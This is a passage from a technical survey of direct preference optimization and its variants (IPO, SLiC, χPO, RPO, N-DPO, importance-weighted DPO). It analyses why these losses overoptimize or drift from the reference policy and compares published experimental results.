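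In their toy model, a three-layer network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it to two responses that appeared in none of the training pairs. This matches the argument, but the growing ratio between the two gradients arises partly from taking them with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Neither calculation determines how the network's parameters will move, so the argument is a plausible explanation for the chosen responses' later loss of probability but doesn't prove that it must happen.

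### The restraint on drift weakens with distance

The DPO loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so it should contain something that holds the policy back. Expanding the loss around a margin of zero shows what this is. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the margin is βΔ. For small margins,

−log σ(βΔ) ≈ ln 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The middle term rewards a larger Δ. Only the squared term, which pulls Δ back toward zero, could act as a KL penalty. Nguyen and colleagues examine when it does, building on a result they credit to Tang and colleagues.

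Write a(y) for a response's log-ratio and g(y) for the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. For two responses drawn independently from the same source, the gradient of Δ²/2 is, on average,

2 · average of a(y)g(y) − 2 · (average of a(y)) · (average of g(y)).

If the current policy generated the responses, the average of g(y) is zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, and the average of a(y)g(y) is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀). The gradient of the squared term then points in the same direction as that of a true KL penalty.

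In offline training, the responses come from the reference policy or another fixed source. If they come from the reference policy, the average of a(y) is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), and the average of g(y) is generally not zero once the policy has moved away from the reference. This adds the term 2 · KL(π₀ ‖ π) · (average of g(y)) to the expression. Since training moves against the gradient, this term lowers the probability of the responses the reference policy tends to produce, both chosen and rejected. Its weight grows as KL(π₀ ‖ π) increases.

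The null-space argument applies here too, because the squared term measures only the difference between two log-ratios. If both are −50, Δ and the squared term are zero, even though the policy gives each response only a tiny fraction of its probability under the reference model. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples would include the responses that gained the lost probability.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the loss of restraint with four possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The optimal policy raises the probability of the best response from 10 percent to 18 percent when β = 1 and to 97 percent when β = 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a policy toward the optimum for values of β between 0.05 and 1, and compared the gradient of the squared term with that of the true KL divergence.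 The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but they quickly diverged as β became small, and at some values they pointed in partly opposite directions.

This result about the squared term is exact, but the expansion is accurate only for small margins. At a margin of 2, it gives a loss of 0.193 instead of the true 0.127. At that point in the expansion, the pull toward zero balances the push for a larger margin, whereas the true loss keeps pushing the margin up, though more and more weakly. The calculation therefore describes the start of training well but the later stages only roughly.

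The hypothesis that weak restraint causes the decline in quality has some experimental support. Song and colleagues added to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. On the TL;DR task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the GPT-4 win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues instead reweighted the existing pairs to imitate fresh samples, and also reported less drift at small values of β.

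### How unseen tokens could get inflated values

Rafailov and colleagues also offer an account that treats each token as a separate decision, as reinforcement learning does. An unfinished response has a value, which depends on how much reward its possible continuations could earn. Let v(t) be the estimated value of continuing with token t. The value of the unfinished response is then

V = β log Σ π₀(t) · exp(v(t)/β),

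where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, including those that never appear at this point in the training data.

V is close to the average of the token values under the reference policy when β is large, and close to the highest token value when β is small. Suppose common tokens with a total probability of 99 percent have a value of 0, and one rare token with a probability of 1 percent has an overestimated value of 1. Then V is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. If the rare token's value were instead underestimated at −1, V would stay close to zero. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel, and when β is small they make V too high overall.

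The inflated value also affects earlier tokens, because the value of each unfinished response depends on the values of its one-token continuations. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this bootstrapping and have long known that it can produce errors for actions missing from the data.

The account would explain why models drift more at a small β, and why the implicit reward can fit the labeled pairs while the model writes poor responses, but it has less evidence behind it than the other mechanisms described here. DPO never calculates these values or trains the model to match them. Rafailov and colleagues derive them by reinterpreting a trained policy's probabilities, and they report no experiment that tests whether errors spread in this way.

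### Shared parameters decide which responses gain

The null-space proofs treat a policy as a table in which each response's probability can change independently of the others, as long as they all sum to one. A real network uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. One can reasonably object that a network therefore can't move freely among all the policies a table allows.

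Song and colleagues argue that DPO works because of this sharing. They show that, with a linear model and data that cover the relevant features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even when no pair contains it, while lowering the probability of both labeled responses.

To see how this is possible, suppose three responses have 1, 2 and 3 units of some feature, start at 33 percent each, and have log-probabilities that change in proportion to the feature. The only training pair prefers the response with 2 units to the one with 1. Once training has raised the weight on the feature by 1, the probabilities are 9, 24 and 67 percent. The chosen response has lost probability, and the response outside the data has gained it. This is an improvement if the feature is accuracy, but if the feature is length, the model now mostly writes the longest response.

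Sharing parameters therefore directs the drift but doesn't prevent it. Fisch and colleagues prove a version of this for a bag-of-words model, which gives each word in the vocabulary a single weight and ignores word order. In this model, DPO moves probability toward sequences of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

For example, suppose a model writes three-word responses from a five-word vocabulary, and "good clear summary" is preferred to "bad short summary". Training raises the weights of "good" and "clear", lowers those of "bad" and "short", and leaves "summary" alone. All 125 possible responses start with a probability of 0.8 percent. The loss falls throughout training, but the probability of the chosen response rises and then falls. It is 2.0 percent, close to its peak, when the weights have moved by 1, and 0.6 percent when they have moved by 3.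 By then, sequences containing only "good" and "clear", such as "good good clear", hold 92 percent of the probability.

A language model takes context into account, so it can avoid such repetition in ways that a bag-of-words model can't, but the direction of its drift is much harder to predict. Razin and colleagues' theory also simplifies the network, by letting hidden states change independently, and they write that it is generally difficult to describe which longer responses will gain probability. In their refusal experiment, which used ordinary language models, probability shifted to the responses that the training was supposed to discourage, so sharing parameters doesn't guarantee that the model drifts in a good direction.

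## What the IPO and SLiC losses change

The DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly with near certainty. Identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) instead set a finite target for the margin, which should limit drift. IPO does drift less than DPO at the same β, but SLiC overoptimizes much as DPO does. When developers tune β separately for each loss, most of IPO's advantage disappears.

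### Three functions of the same margin

Write m for a pair's margin, β times its difference in log-ratios. All three methods minimize the average of a convex function g(m) over the preference pairs:

- DPO: g(m) = −log σ(m)
- IPO: g(m) = (m − 1)²
- SLiC: g(m) = max(0, 1 − m)

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses are old losses from binary classification. DPO uses the logistic loss from logistic regression, IPO uses the squared loss from least-squares classification, and SLiC uses the hinge loss from support vector machines. Each replaces a count of misranked pairs, which is hard to minimize directly.

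The slope of g determines how hard training pushes on a pair. This table gives −g′(m), which is positive when training pushes the margin m up and negative when it pushes the margin down. The numbers are best compared within a column, because common optimizers largely cancel differences in overall scale.

| Margin | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |
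| 4 | 0.02 | −6 | 0 |

DPO never stops pushing the margin up. SLiC stops once the margin passes 1, and IPO pushes it back down.

The SLiC loss here is an adaptation. In the original, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimized

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y*|x),

where δ is the target and y* is a response for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The first term uses raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy. The fine-tuning term, weighted by λ, keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory.

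*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Liu and colleagues with dividing by the reference policy's probabilities, which made SLiC a hinge-loss version of DPO. Tang and colleagues use that version without the fine-tuning term, and Rafailov and colleagues give the same formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as SLiC-HF and shows how to select it in TRL, a standard training library, with the setting "hinge". Experiments on this version provide little evidence about the original SLiC.

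### Why the best margin for DPO can be infinite

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for IPO. If one response beats another every time, the Bradley-Terry model can give it a win probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever β is, because an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite.

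Suppose judges disagree about a pair, preferring the first response with probability p, and the data contain both labels in that proportion. The average loss is then p·g(m) + (1 − p)·g(−m), where m is the margin in favor of the first response.

For DPO, the average loss is smallest when σ(m) = p, which gives m = log[p/(1 − p)]. For IPO, setting the derivative to zero gives 2p(m − 1) + 2(1 − p)(m + 1) = 0, so m = 2p − 1. For SLiC, the average loss for m between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)m, which falls as m grows if p is above 0.5. For m above 1, it is (1 − p)(1 + m), which rises with m unless p = 1.

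| Probability p | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO | Best margin, SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

Dividing by β gives the difference in log-ratios. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the optimal difference is 46 for DPO and 9.8 for IPO. SLiC's target is the same whether the preference is narrow or overwhelming.

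Preference data can often show p = 1 even though people seldom agree completely, because training uses the labels in the dataset, not the true probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a few labels can easily be unanimous when the true probability is 0.8. Three independent judges would all pick the better response 51 percent of the time. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and at a true probability of 0.8 a fifth of the labels favor the worse response.

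A reward model in RLHF has the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this does less harm in RLHF because developers regularize reward models, so the models underfit the labels and their scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO starts from a more general objective, in which the policy maximizes the average of Ψ(q) minus a KL penalty. Here q is the probability that one of the policy's responses is preferred to a response from the source of the training data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. On that scale, an improvement from 99 to 99.75 percent counts about as much as one from 50 to 80 percent. IPO is named for the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which makes the second improvement count 40 times as much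 as the first. Because q can't exceed 1, the possible gain is bounded, so the KL penalty always affects the optimal policy.

For example, suppose a reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50 percent each, and the first always wins. The DPO optimum gives the first response 100 percent at any β. The IPO optimum gives it 99.995 percent at β = 0.1, 73 percent at β = 1 and 52 percent at β = 10.

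Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with three possible responses, on data in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong. They also report that DPO reduces a response's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison. They expect this to be more common in real data, where most responses appear rarely or only once.

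None of these experiments involved a language model, and a real training run ends long before any margin becomes infinite. At a margin of 4, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin has fallen to about 4 percent of its initial size. A network also shares parameters across pairs, so contradictory labels on similar pairs limit how large their margins grow. The argument therefore shows that no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss when labels are consistent, but we can't use it to predict how far a particular run will drift.

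### Overoptimization under the three losses

In the Pythia experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, SLiC overoptimized much as DPO did. IPO drifted less from the reference model at the same β and showed little or no decline in the largest model, but the smallest model still overoptimized.

SLiC's resemblance to DPO is surprising, since SLiC, like IPO, has a finite target. One possible reason is that when a pair has a single, consistent label, every margin of 1 or more minimizes SLiC's loss (last row of the table of best margins). Because pairs share parameters, training on other pairs can push a margin well past 1. IPO then pulls the margin back, but SLiC does not. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

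IPO's better result could mean that its models write better summaries at a given KL divergence from the reference policy, or only that they stay closer to that policy. Their lower KL divergence supports the second explanation. If the IPO runs ended before reaching the divergence at which quality starts to fall, their curve would show no decline even if IPO does nothing to prevent one at that divergence.

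IPO also does not stop probability from moving to unlabeled responses, as the toy experiment with 27 sequences showed. Its loss sets a target only for the difference between two log-ratios, so both can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss.

The IPO paper gives its own example with three responses, only the first two of which appear in the data. If the first always beats the second and β = 1, every policy that makes the first 2.72 times as probable as the second minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution, but their proof assumes that the data source can produce every response that the policy can.

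A finite target can still help indirectly, because the side effects of training on a pair shrink as its margin approaches 1.

### The same β is a stronger constraint in IPO

Comparing losses at equal β is not quite fair to DPO. Tang and colleagues expand each loss around a margin of zero and find that every smooth one initially behaves like IPO with a rescaled β. The scaling factor is |g″(0)/g′(0)|, which is 2/2 = 1 for IPO and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for DPO. Near the start of training, DPO with β = 0.1 therefore resembles IPO with β = 0.05. In this approximation, its target log-ratio difference is 20, compared with 10 for IPO at β = 0.1. The factor has no useful value for SLiC, because the hinge loss is linear up to a margin of 1, where it has a corner.

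IPO's target log-ratio difference depends on the notation. The target is 1/β in the common form of the loss, (m − 1)², and 1/(2τ) in the original IPO paper, so a coefficient of 0.1 means a target of 10 in the first convention and 5 in the second.

Averaging over tokens would matter even more. The original IPO uses the log-ratio of the whole response, as DPO does. If an implementation divided each log-ratio by the number of tokens, the difference between two 50-token responses at β = 0.1 would need to average 10 per token, or 500 in total, to reach IPO's target. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable at the same β.

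Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six losses, including the three discussed here, over a wide range of β. They used two learning rates and evaluated each run every 2,000 updates up to 20,000. A preference model with 11 billion parameters measured gold quality by comparing the summaries with those of a fixed policy.

Under every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar divergences, so a developer could reach roughly the same quality with any of the losses by choosing a suitable β and stopping point.

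The losses needed different values of β to get there. At large values of β, IPO's squared loss gave a lower median KL divergence than DPO's logistic loss, with the hinge loss in between. The squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10, although another analysis in the paper puts the best value for DPO nearer 1. In a separate test, a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries from each policy. The losses again did about equally well, and the choice of β appeared to matter more than the choice of loss.

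This is good evidence that IPO's advantage comes mainly from drifting less at a given β. It isn't conclusive, since Tang and colleagues studied one task and pooled many runs in each curve, which could hide small differences between losses.

They also found little difference in KL divergence between the losses when β was small. They attribute this to the weak link between the offline penalty and the true KL divergence once a policy has moved far from the reference model. A simpler factor may be that runs end before many pairs reach IPO's target log-ratio difference, which is 100 at β = 0.01. Until a pair reaches that target, IPO pushes its margin up just as DPO does.

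### Tuned comparisons of IPO and DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, covering eight algorithms, including DPO and IPO but not SLiC. For each algorithm, they tried at least six values of β and usually several learning rates, then compared the best results.

On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o as the judge, DPO won 91.2 percent of comparisons and IPO won 91.4 percent. The fine-tuned model they both started from won 35.6 percent. With 500 summaries, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the 0.2-point gap is too small to distinguish DPO from IPO.

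They also trained three models on the UltraFeedback pairs to follow general instructions. The main difference they found was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's separately. On Mistral 7B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on every reported measure. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar separation, but results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

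The best pairwise loss varied by model. IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate (adjusted for answer length) on Mistral 7B, while ORPO, another pairwise method, did best overall on the larger Llama model.

The best settings support the view that IPO is more restrictive at the same β. Gorbatovski and colleagues write the IPO target as 1/(2β), so the table doubles their IPO values to match the scale of the common form.

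| Model and task | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO (common form) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions | 0.005 | 0.002 |

IPO's best β is lower in all four cases, by a factor of 1.5 to 5. These factors are rough because the tested values were far apart and the two methods' best learning rates sometimes differed.

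At β = 0.002, IPO's target for the log-ratio difference is 500, so when a pair reaches a difference of 50, the loss gradient with respect to that difference is still 90 percent of its initial value. The finite target is the theoretical reason for preferring IPO, but it may therefore have had little effect in the best IPO runs.

But a comparison of best results can't show what happens when a developer chooses β badly. A developer who can't train and evaluate many models may still be safer with IPO, and the Pythia results somewhat support this.

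### Little evidence on response length

There is little experimental evidence on whether a finite target also limits the growth of responses. Zhao and colleagues measured length for the original SLiC-HF loss, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 64,000 human-labeled pairs of Reddit summaries. When they trained directly on those pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without leveling off.

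The best checkpoint, chosen with a separate ranking model, produced summaries averaging 41.0 words, compared with 23.6 before preference training and 27.1 in the human-written references. The ranking model ranked them above the references 82.9 percent of the time, up from 45.0 percent before preference training. Simply fine-tuning on the chosen summaries raised the average length to 31.2 words, so imitation could account for part of the increase in length.

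Training was more stable when the pairs came from the model's own summaries, ranked by another model. Summaries then averaged about 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on the human-labeled pairs was less stable because other models had written the summaries in them.

The original hinge loss thus didn't prevent length growth, but this may not be true of the version that includes the reference policy. There seems to be no comparable measurement for IPO. Rafailov and colleagues analyzed length in DPO, and IPO's length-controlled win rates don't show how long its answers were.

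## Holding the model closer to its starting point

IPO limits how far apart a pair's two log-ratios can move, but it doesn't stop probability from shifting to responses outside the data. Several later methods are designed to keep the policy itself closer to the reference policy. Some penalize large increases in probability more steeply, some anchor the probabilities of the labeled responses, and one gives less weight to pairs that the policy has become unlikely to generate. A developer can also raise β or stop training sooner, so the new methods need to outperform these simpler options.

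### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty behind DPO is too weak. Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of the loss. Write u for π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The implicit reward in DPO is β log u. In χPO it is

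β(u + log u).

The extra u comes from adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective, the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (u − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. For mild changes, it is close to the KL divergence. In the earlier example, where the probabilities shift from 50 and 50 percent to 80 and 20 percent, the chi-squared divergence is 0.18 and the KL divergence is 0.19. But if the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence is about 500 and the KL divergence is only 6.9.

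Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties gives a reward of β(u + log u) plus a constant that cancels within each pair. The logarithm is needed because under the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails.

If a response has a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, then, ignoring the constant, DPO gives log u = 10, so the response can become about 22,000 times as probable as it was. χPO gives u + log u = 10, so u ≈ 7.9. Halving β raises the ratio to about 485 million under DPO and about 17 under χPO. The largest possible ratio grows exponentially with reward divided by β under DPO, but only linearly under χPO.

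The new term restrains increases in u but has little effect on decreases. When u is 0.01, log u is −4.61 and u + log u is −4.60, so the two losses are almost the same. If both responses in a pair have already lost most of their probability, χPO lets both keep falling nearly as freely as DPO does.

### What the chi-squared guarantee requires

The argument for the chi-squared penalty is that it grows with the error the learned reward could make on a new policy's responses. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 over the reference policy's responses. On a response that the reference policy writes once in a thousand tries, the reward could be wrong by about 0.32 without raising that overall error above 0.01. More generally, the average error over another policy's responses can be up to about √C times the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's. Here C is the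 ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's responses, and it equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence.

Huang and colleagues use this to prove that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is calculated for the comparison policy. The data therefore only need to cover that policy. If it always gives a response that the reference policy gives half the time, C is 2. If the reference policy gives that response once in a thousand times, C is 1,000, and the same guarantee requires 500 times as many pairs. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the largest C among all the policies the network could represent, including those that put all their probability on unlabeled responses.

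The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with bounded rewards, pairs sampled from the reference policy, and a network that can represent the optimal policy. It also assumes a bound on the difference in implicit reward between any two responses, labeled or not. The proof relies heavily on this last assumption, which caps u for every response at roughly the bound divided by β. A loss computed on labeled pairs can't enforce such a cap on responses outside those pairs. Huang and colleagues reply that the optimal policy satisfies a bound of this kind anyway, so ruling out networks that break it loses nothing. They also clip the margin in the loss.

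β is also hard to choose, because the best value depends on C, which a developer doesn't know. A default proportional to 1/√n still gives a guarantee, but the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this type if preferences don't follow a single score per response, as when they are circular.

They illustrate the difference from DPO with four responses. With n = 10, the reference policy gives a safe response 50 percent, two rare responses 5 percent each and a poor one 40 percent. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two have 0. Suppose no pair contains either rare response, and the fitted reward gives the 1 to the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies for that mistaken reward are:

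| Policy | Safe response | Overrated rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO has lowered the probability of every response that could be in the data, the same displacement seen in trained networks.

With a larger β, DPO does nearly as well as χPO in this example, earning an average reward of 0.33 at β = 0.5. The difference between the two matters more as the dataset grows, because χPO can lower β in proportion to 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000 pairs, while DPO overoptimizes in this example at any β below 1/(2 ln n), or 0.054. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO does worse than χPO at every β.

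### How chi-squared optimization performs on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR pairs and using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent at the end of training, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
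| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO is far more forgiving of a small β or too many epochs. It isn't immune to overoptimization, since its win rate at β = 0.05 also fell by 8.5 points between one epoch and four. And at the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 for one epoch, the two methods are too close to separate.

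Comparing χPO and DPO at equal β favors χPO, as it favored IPO. Near the start of training, u + log u changes twice as fast as log u, so χPO with β = 0.05 initially resembles DPO with β = 0.1. This difference can't explain the results at β = 0.005, where doubling β would still leave DPO with a very weak penalty. But part of χPO's advantage at β = 0.05 may come from a stronger constraint rather than a better one.

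### Adding a supervised term

A simpler remedy is to keep the DPO loss and add ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response:

−log σ(margin) − λ log π(y⁺|x).

Regularized preference optimization (RPO), also known as DPO+SFT, directly opposes the fall in the chosen response's probability. In the earlier numerical example, the DPO loss was lower when the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell to 0.005 and 0.001 than when they moved to 0.015 and 0.010. With the SFT term added at weight λ, the second outcome has the lower loss for any λ above about 0.05.

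RPO also has a theoretical justification based on pessimism. The goal is to find the policy that performs best, relative to a baseline policy, under the least favorable reward function that fits the labels reasonably well. The resulting objective is the DPO loss plus a supervised term on the baseline's responses. If the reference policy is the baseline, the supervised term amounts to a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), which rises when the labeled responses all lose probability together.

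The existing proofs require the set of policies to be convex, which roughly means that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent a blend of them. Neural networks don't satisfy this. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity the guarantee no longer holds, and that the objective fails on a version of their four-response example.

The supervised term has also done poorly in practice. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models for one epoch on UltraFeedback and tuned each method separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions.

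| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO+SFT | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

DPO+SFT scored below plain DPO on all three models and below the starting model on two. One likely reason is that the SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, which other models wrote and which may be worse than what a well-trained model already produces. But on a group of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Mistral model gained 3.9 points with DPO+SFT and lost 2.8 with DPO.

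### Keeping a pair's total probability constant

N-DPO, the last row of the table, is the method Im and colleagues propose. Its penalty keeps the combined probability of the two responses near its original value:

λ · ( log { [π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x) + π₀(y⁻|x)] } )².

In the numerical example, the reference policy gives the pair a total probability of 0.030. When the two responses' probabilities change to 0.015 and 0.010, the total is 0.025 and the penalty is 0.03λ. When they fall to 0.005 and 0.001, the total is 0.006 and the penalty is 2.6λ. The penalty mainly pushes probability taken from one response toward the other and, unlike the supervised term, doesn't reward raising the chosen response's probability without limit.

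Whole-response probabilities are tiny and very sensitive to length, so Im and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities in both the penalty and the DPO term. This averaging itself changes DPO, but N-DPO did better with the penalty than with averaging alone.

They also looked at which tokens account for the falling probabilities. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in each response was typically about −10. One token with a log-ratio of −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. Most tokens change far less, which may be why answers can improve while the chosen responses become much less likely. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme drops.

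### Distilling a reward model, with pessimism

Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model that DPO removed, but without reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model r to the preference pairs, then train the policy so that its margin matches the difference between the two scores. For responses y₁ and y₂, with m as the margin of the first over the second, the loss is

(m − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])².

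This is the IPO loss with a separate target for each pair. If the reward model scores one response 1.4 higher than the other, the target for the log-ratio difference is 14 at β = 0.1. A narrow preference gets a smaller target than an overwhelming one. The loss also requires no labels of its own, so a developer can apply it to new response pairs scored by the reward model, which constrains more of the policy.

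The targets are only as accurate as the reward model, and the loss still depends only on the difference between log-ratios. The pessimistic version addresses both problems. It uses several reward models and, among the policies consistent with at least one of them, prefers the one with the smallest KL(π₀ ‖ π). A high score from one reward model therefore isn't enough to move the policy far from its starting point if a more conservative reward model also fits the labels. However, it requires training several reward models, which is part of the work DPO was meant to avoid.

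DPO-COV, a 2025 method, extends pessimism to data with other faults. It addresses corrupted labels, overoptimization and verbosity in a single objective, has offline and online versions, and needs no separate reward model. Treating the three problems together makes sense because a wrong label or a preference for length can push the policy just as far as a real difference in quality. For training on corrupted labels with a length penalty, DPO-COV has proven error bounds that shrink with more data as fast as the best known bounds for clean labels without the penalty. These bounds establish only the rate of improvement, not how much quality a developer gives up at a given dataset size.

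### Reweighting the pairs

The restraint built into DPO weakens because training uses responses from a fixed source, while the policy moves away from it. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. They multiply each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)].

If the reference policy generated the pairs, the weighted average of the loss equals, in expectation, its average over pairs sampled from the current policy. If the weights are also held constant when differentiating, the squared term in the expanded loss again has the same gradient as the true KL penalty, up to a constant.

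In the numerical example, a pair whose responses move to 0.015 and 0.010 has a weight of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If they fall to 0.005 and 0.001, the weight is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the pair almost stops affecting training. The average ratio did fall during training, and Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The lower weight stops the policy from drifting further, but it doesn't move probability back from responses outside the data.

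The weights can also become very large. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 10 percent more probable, w is about 13,800, and one pair can dominate an update. Nguyen and colleagues therefore clip the weights. Their preprint gives the formula as max(w, ε), which would set a floor, but they describe clipping to "a maximum value" in the published abstract, so the formula should presumably read min(w, ε). A floor would also keep the weights of displaced pairs from shrinking, which would remove the effect that resembles early stopping. In their tests, log ε = 1 worked best, with a win rate of about 92 percent, while larger values let a few pairs dominate.

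The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR summaries for two epochs. It compared DPO, RPO, χPO, DPO with a length penalty, and the paper's own importance-weighted DPO (IS-DPO), each with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and with three random seeds. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, both for labeling the training pairs and for judging whether the trained model's summaries beat the chosen ones.

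At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined, and neither RPO nor the length penalty prevented this. IS-DPO and χPO maintained their performance. IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without using an evaluation set to decide when to stop. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and reached a higher win rate, so its advantage there didn't come from staying closer.

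Nguyen and colleagues also trained the methods for one epoch at β = 0.05 on two broader datasets, the Anthropic dialogue data (first two columns below) and UltraFeedback (last two). The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model (%) | Dialogue, GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
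| RPO | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO led in three columns and χPO led on AlpacaEval 2, all by small margins. The GPT-4 comparison used 256 prompts, which alone gives each win rate a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench results have no error bars. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the column heading suggests. In the GPT-4 comparison, χPO did worse than plain DPO on dialogue, although it had held up well on summaries at β = 0.01. A method that prevents collapse under weak regularization may help little at an ordinary β, or may even slightly reduce quality.

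### Compared with early stopping or a larger β

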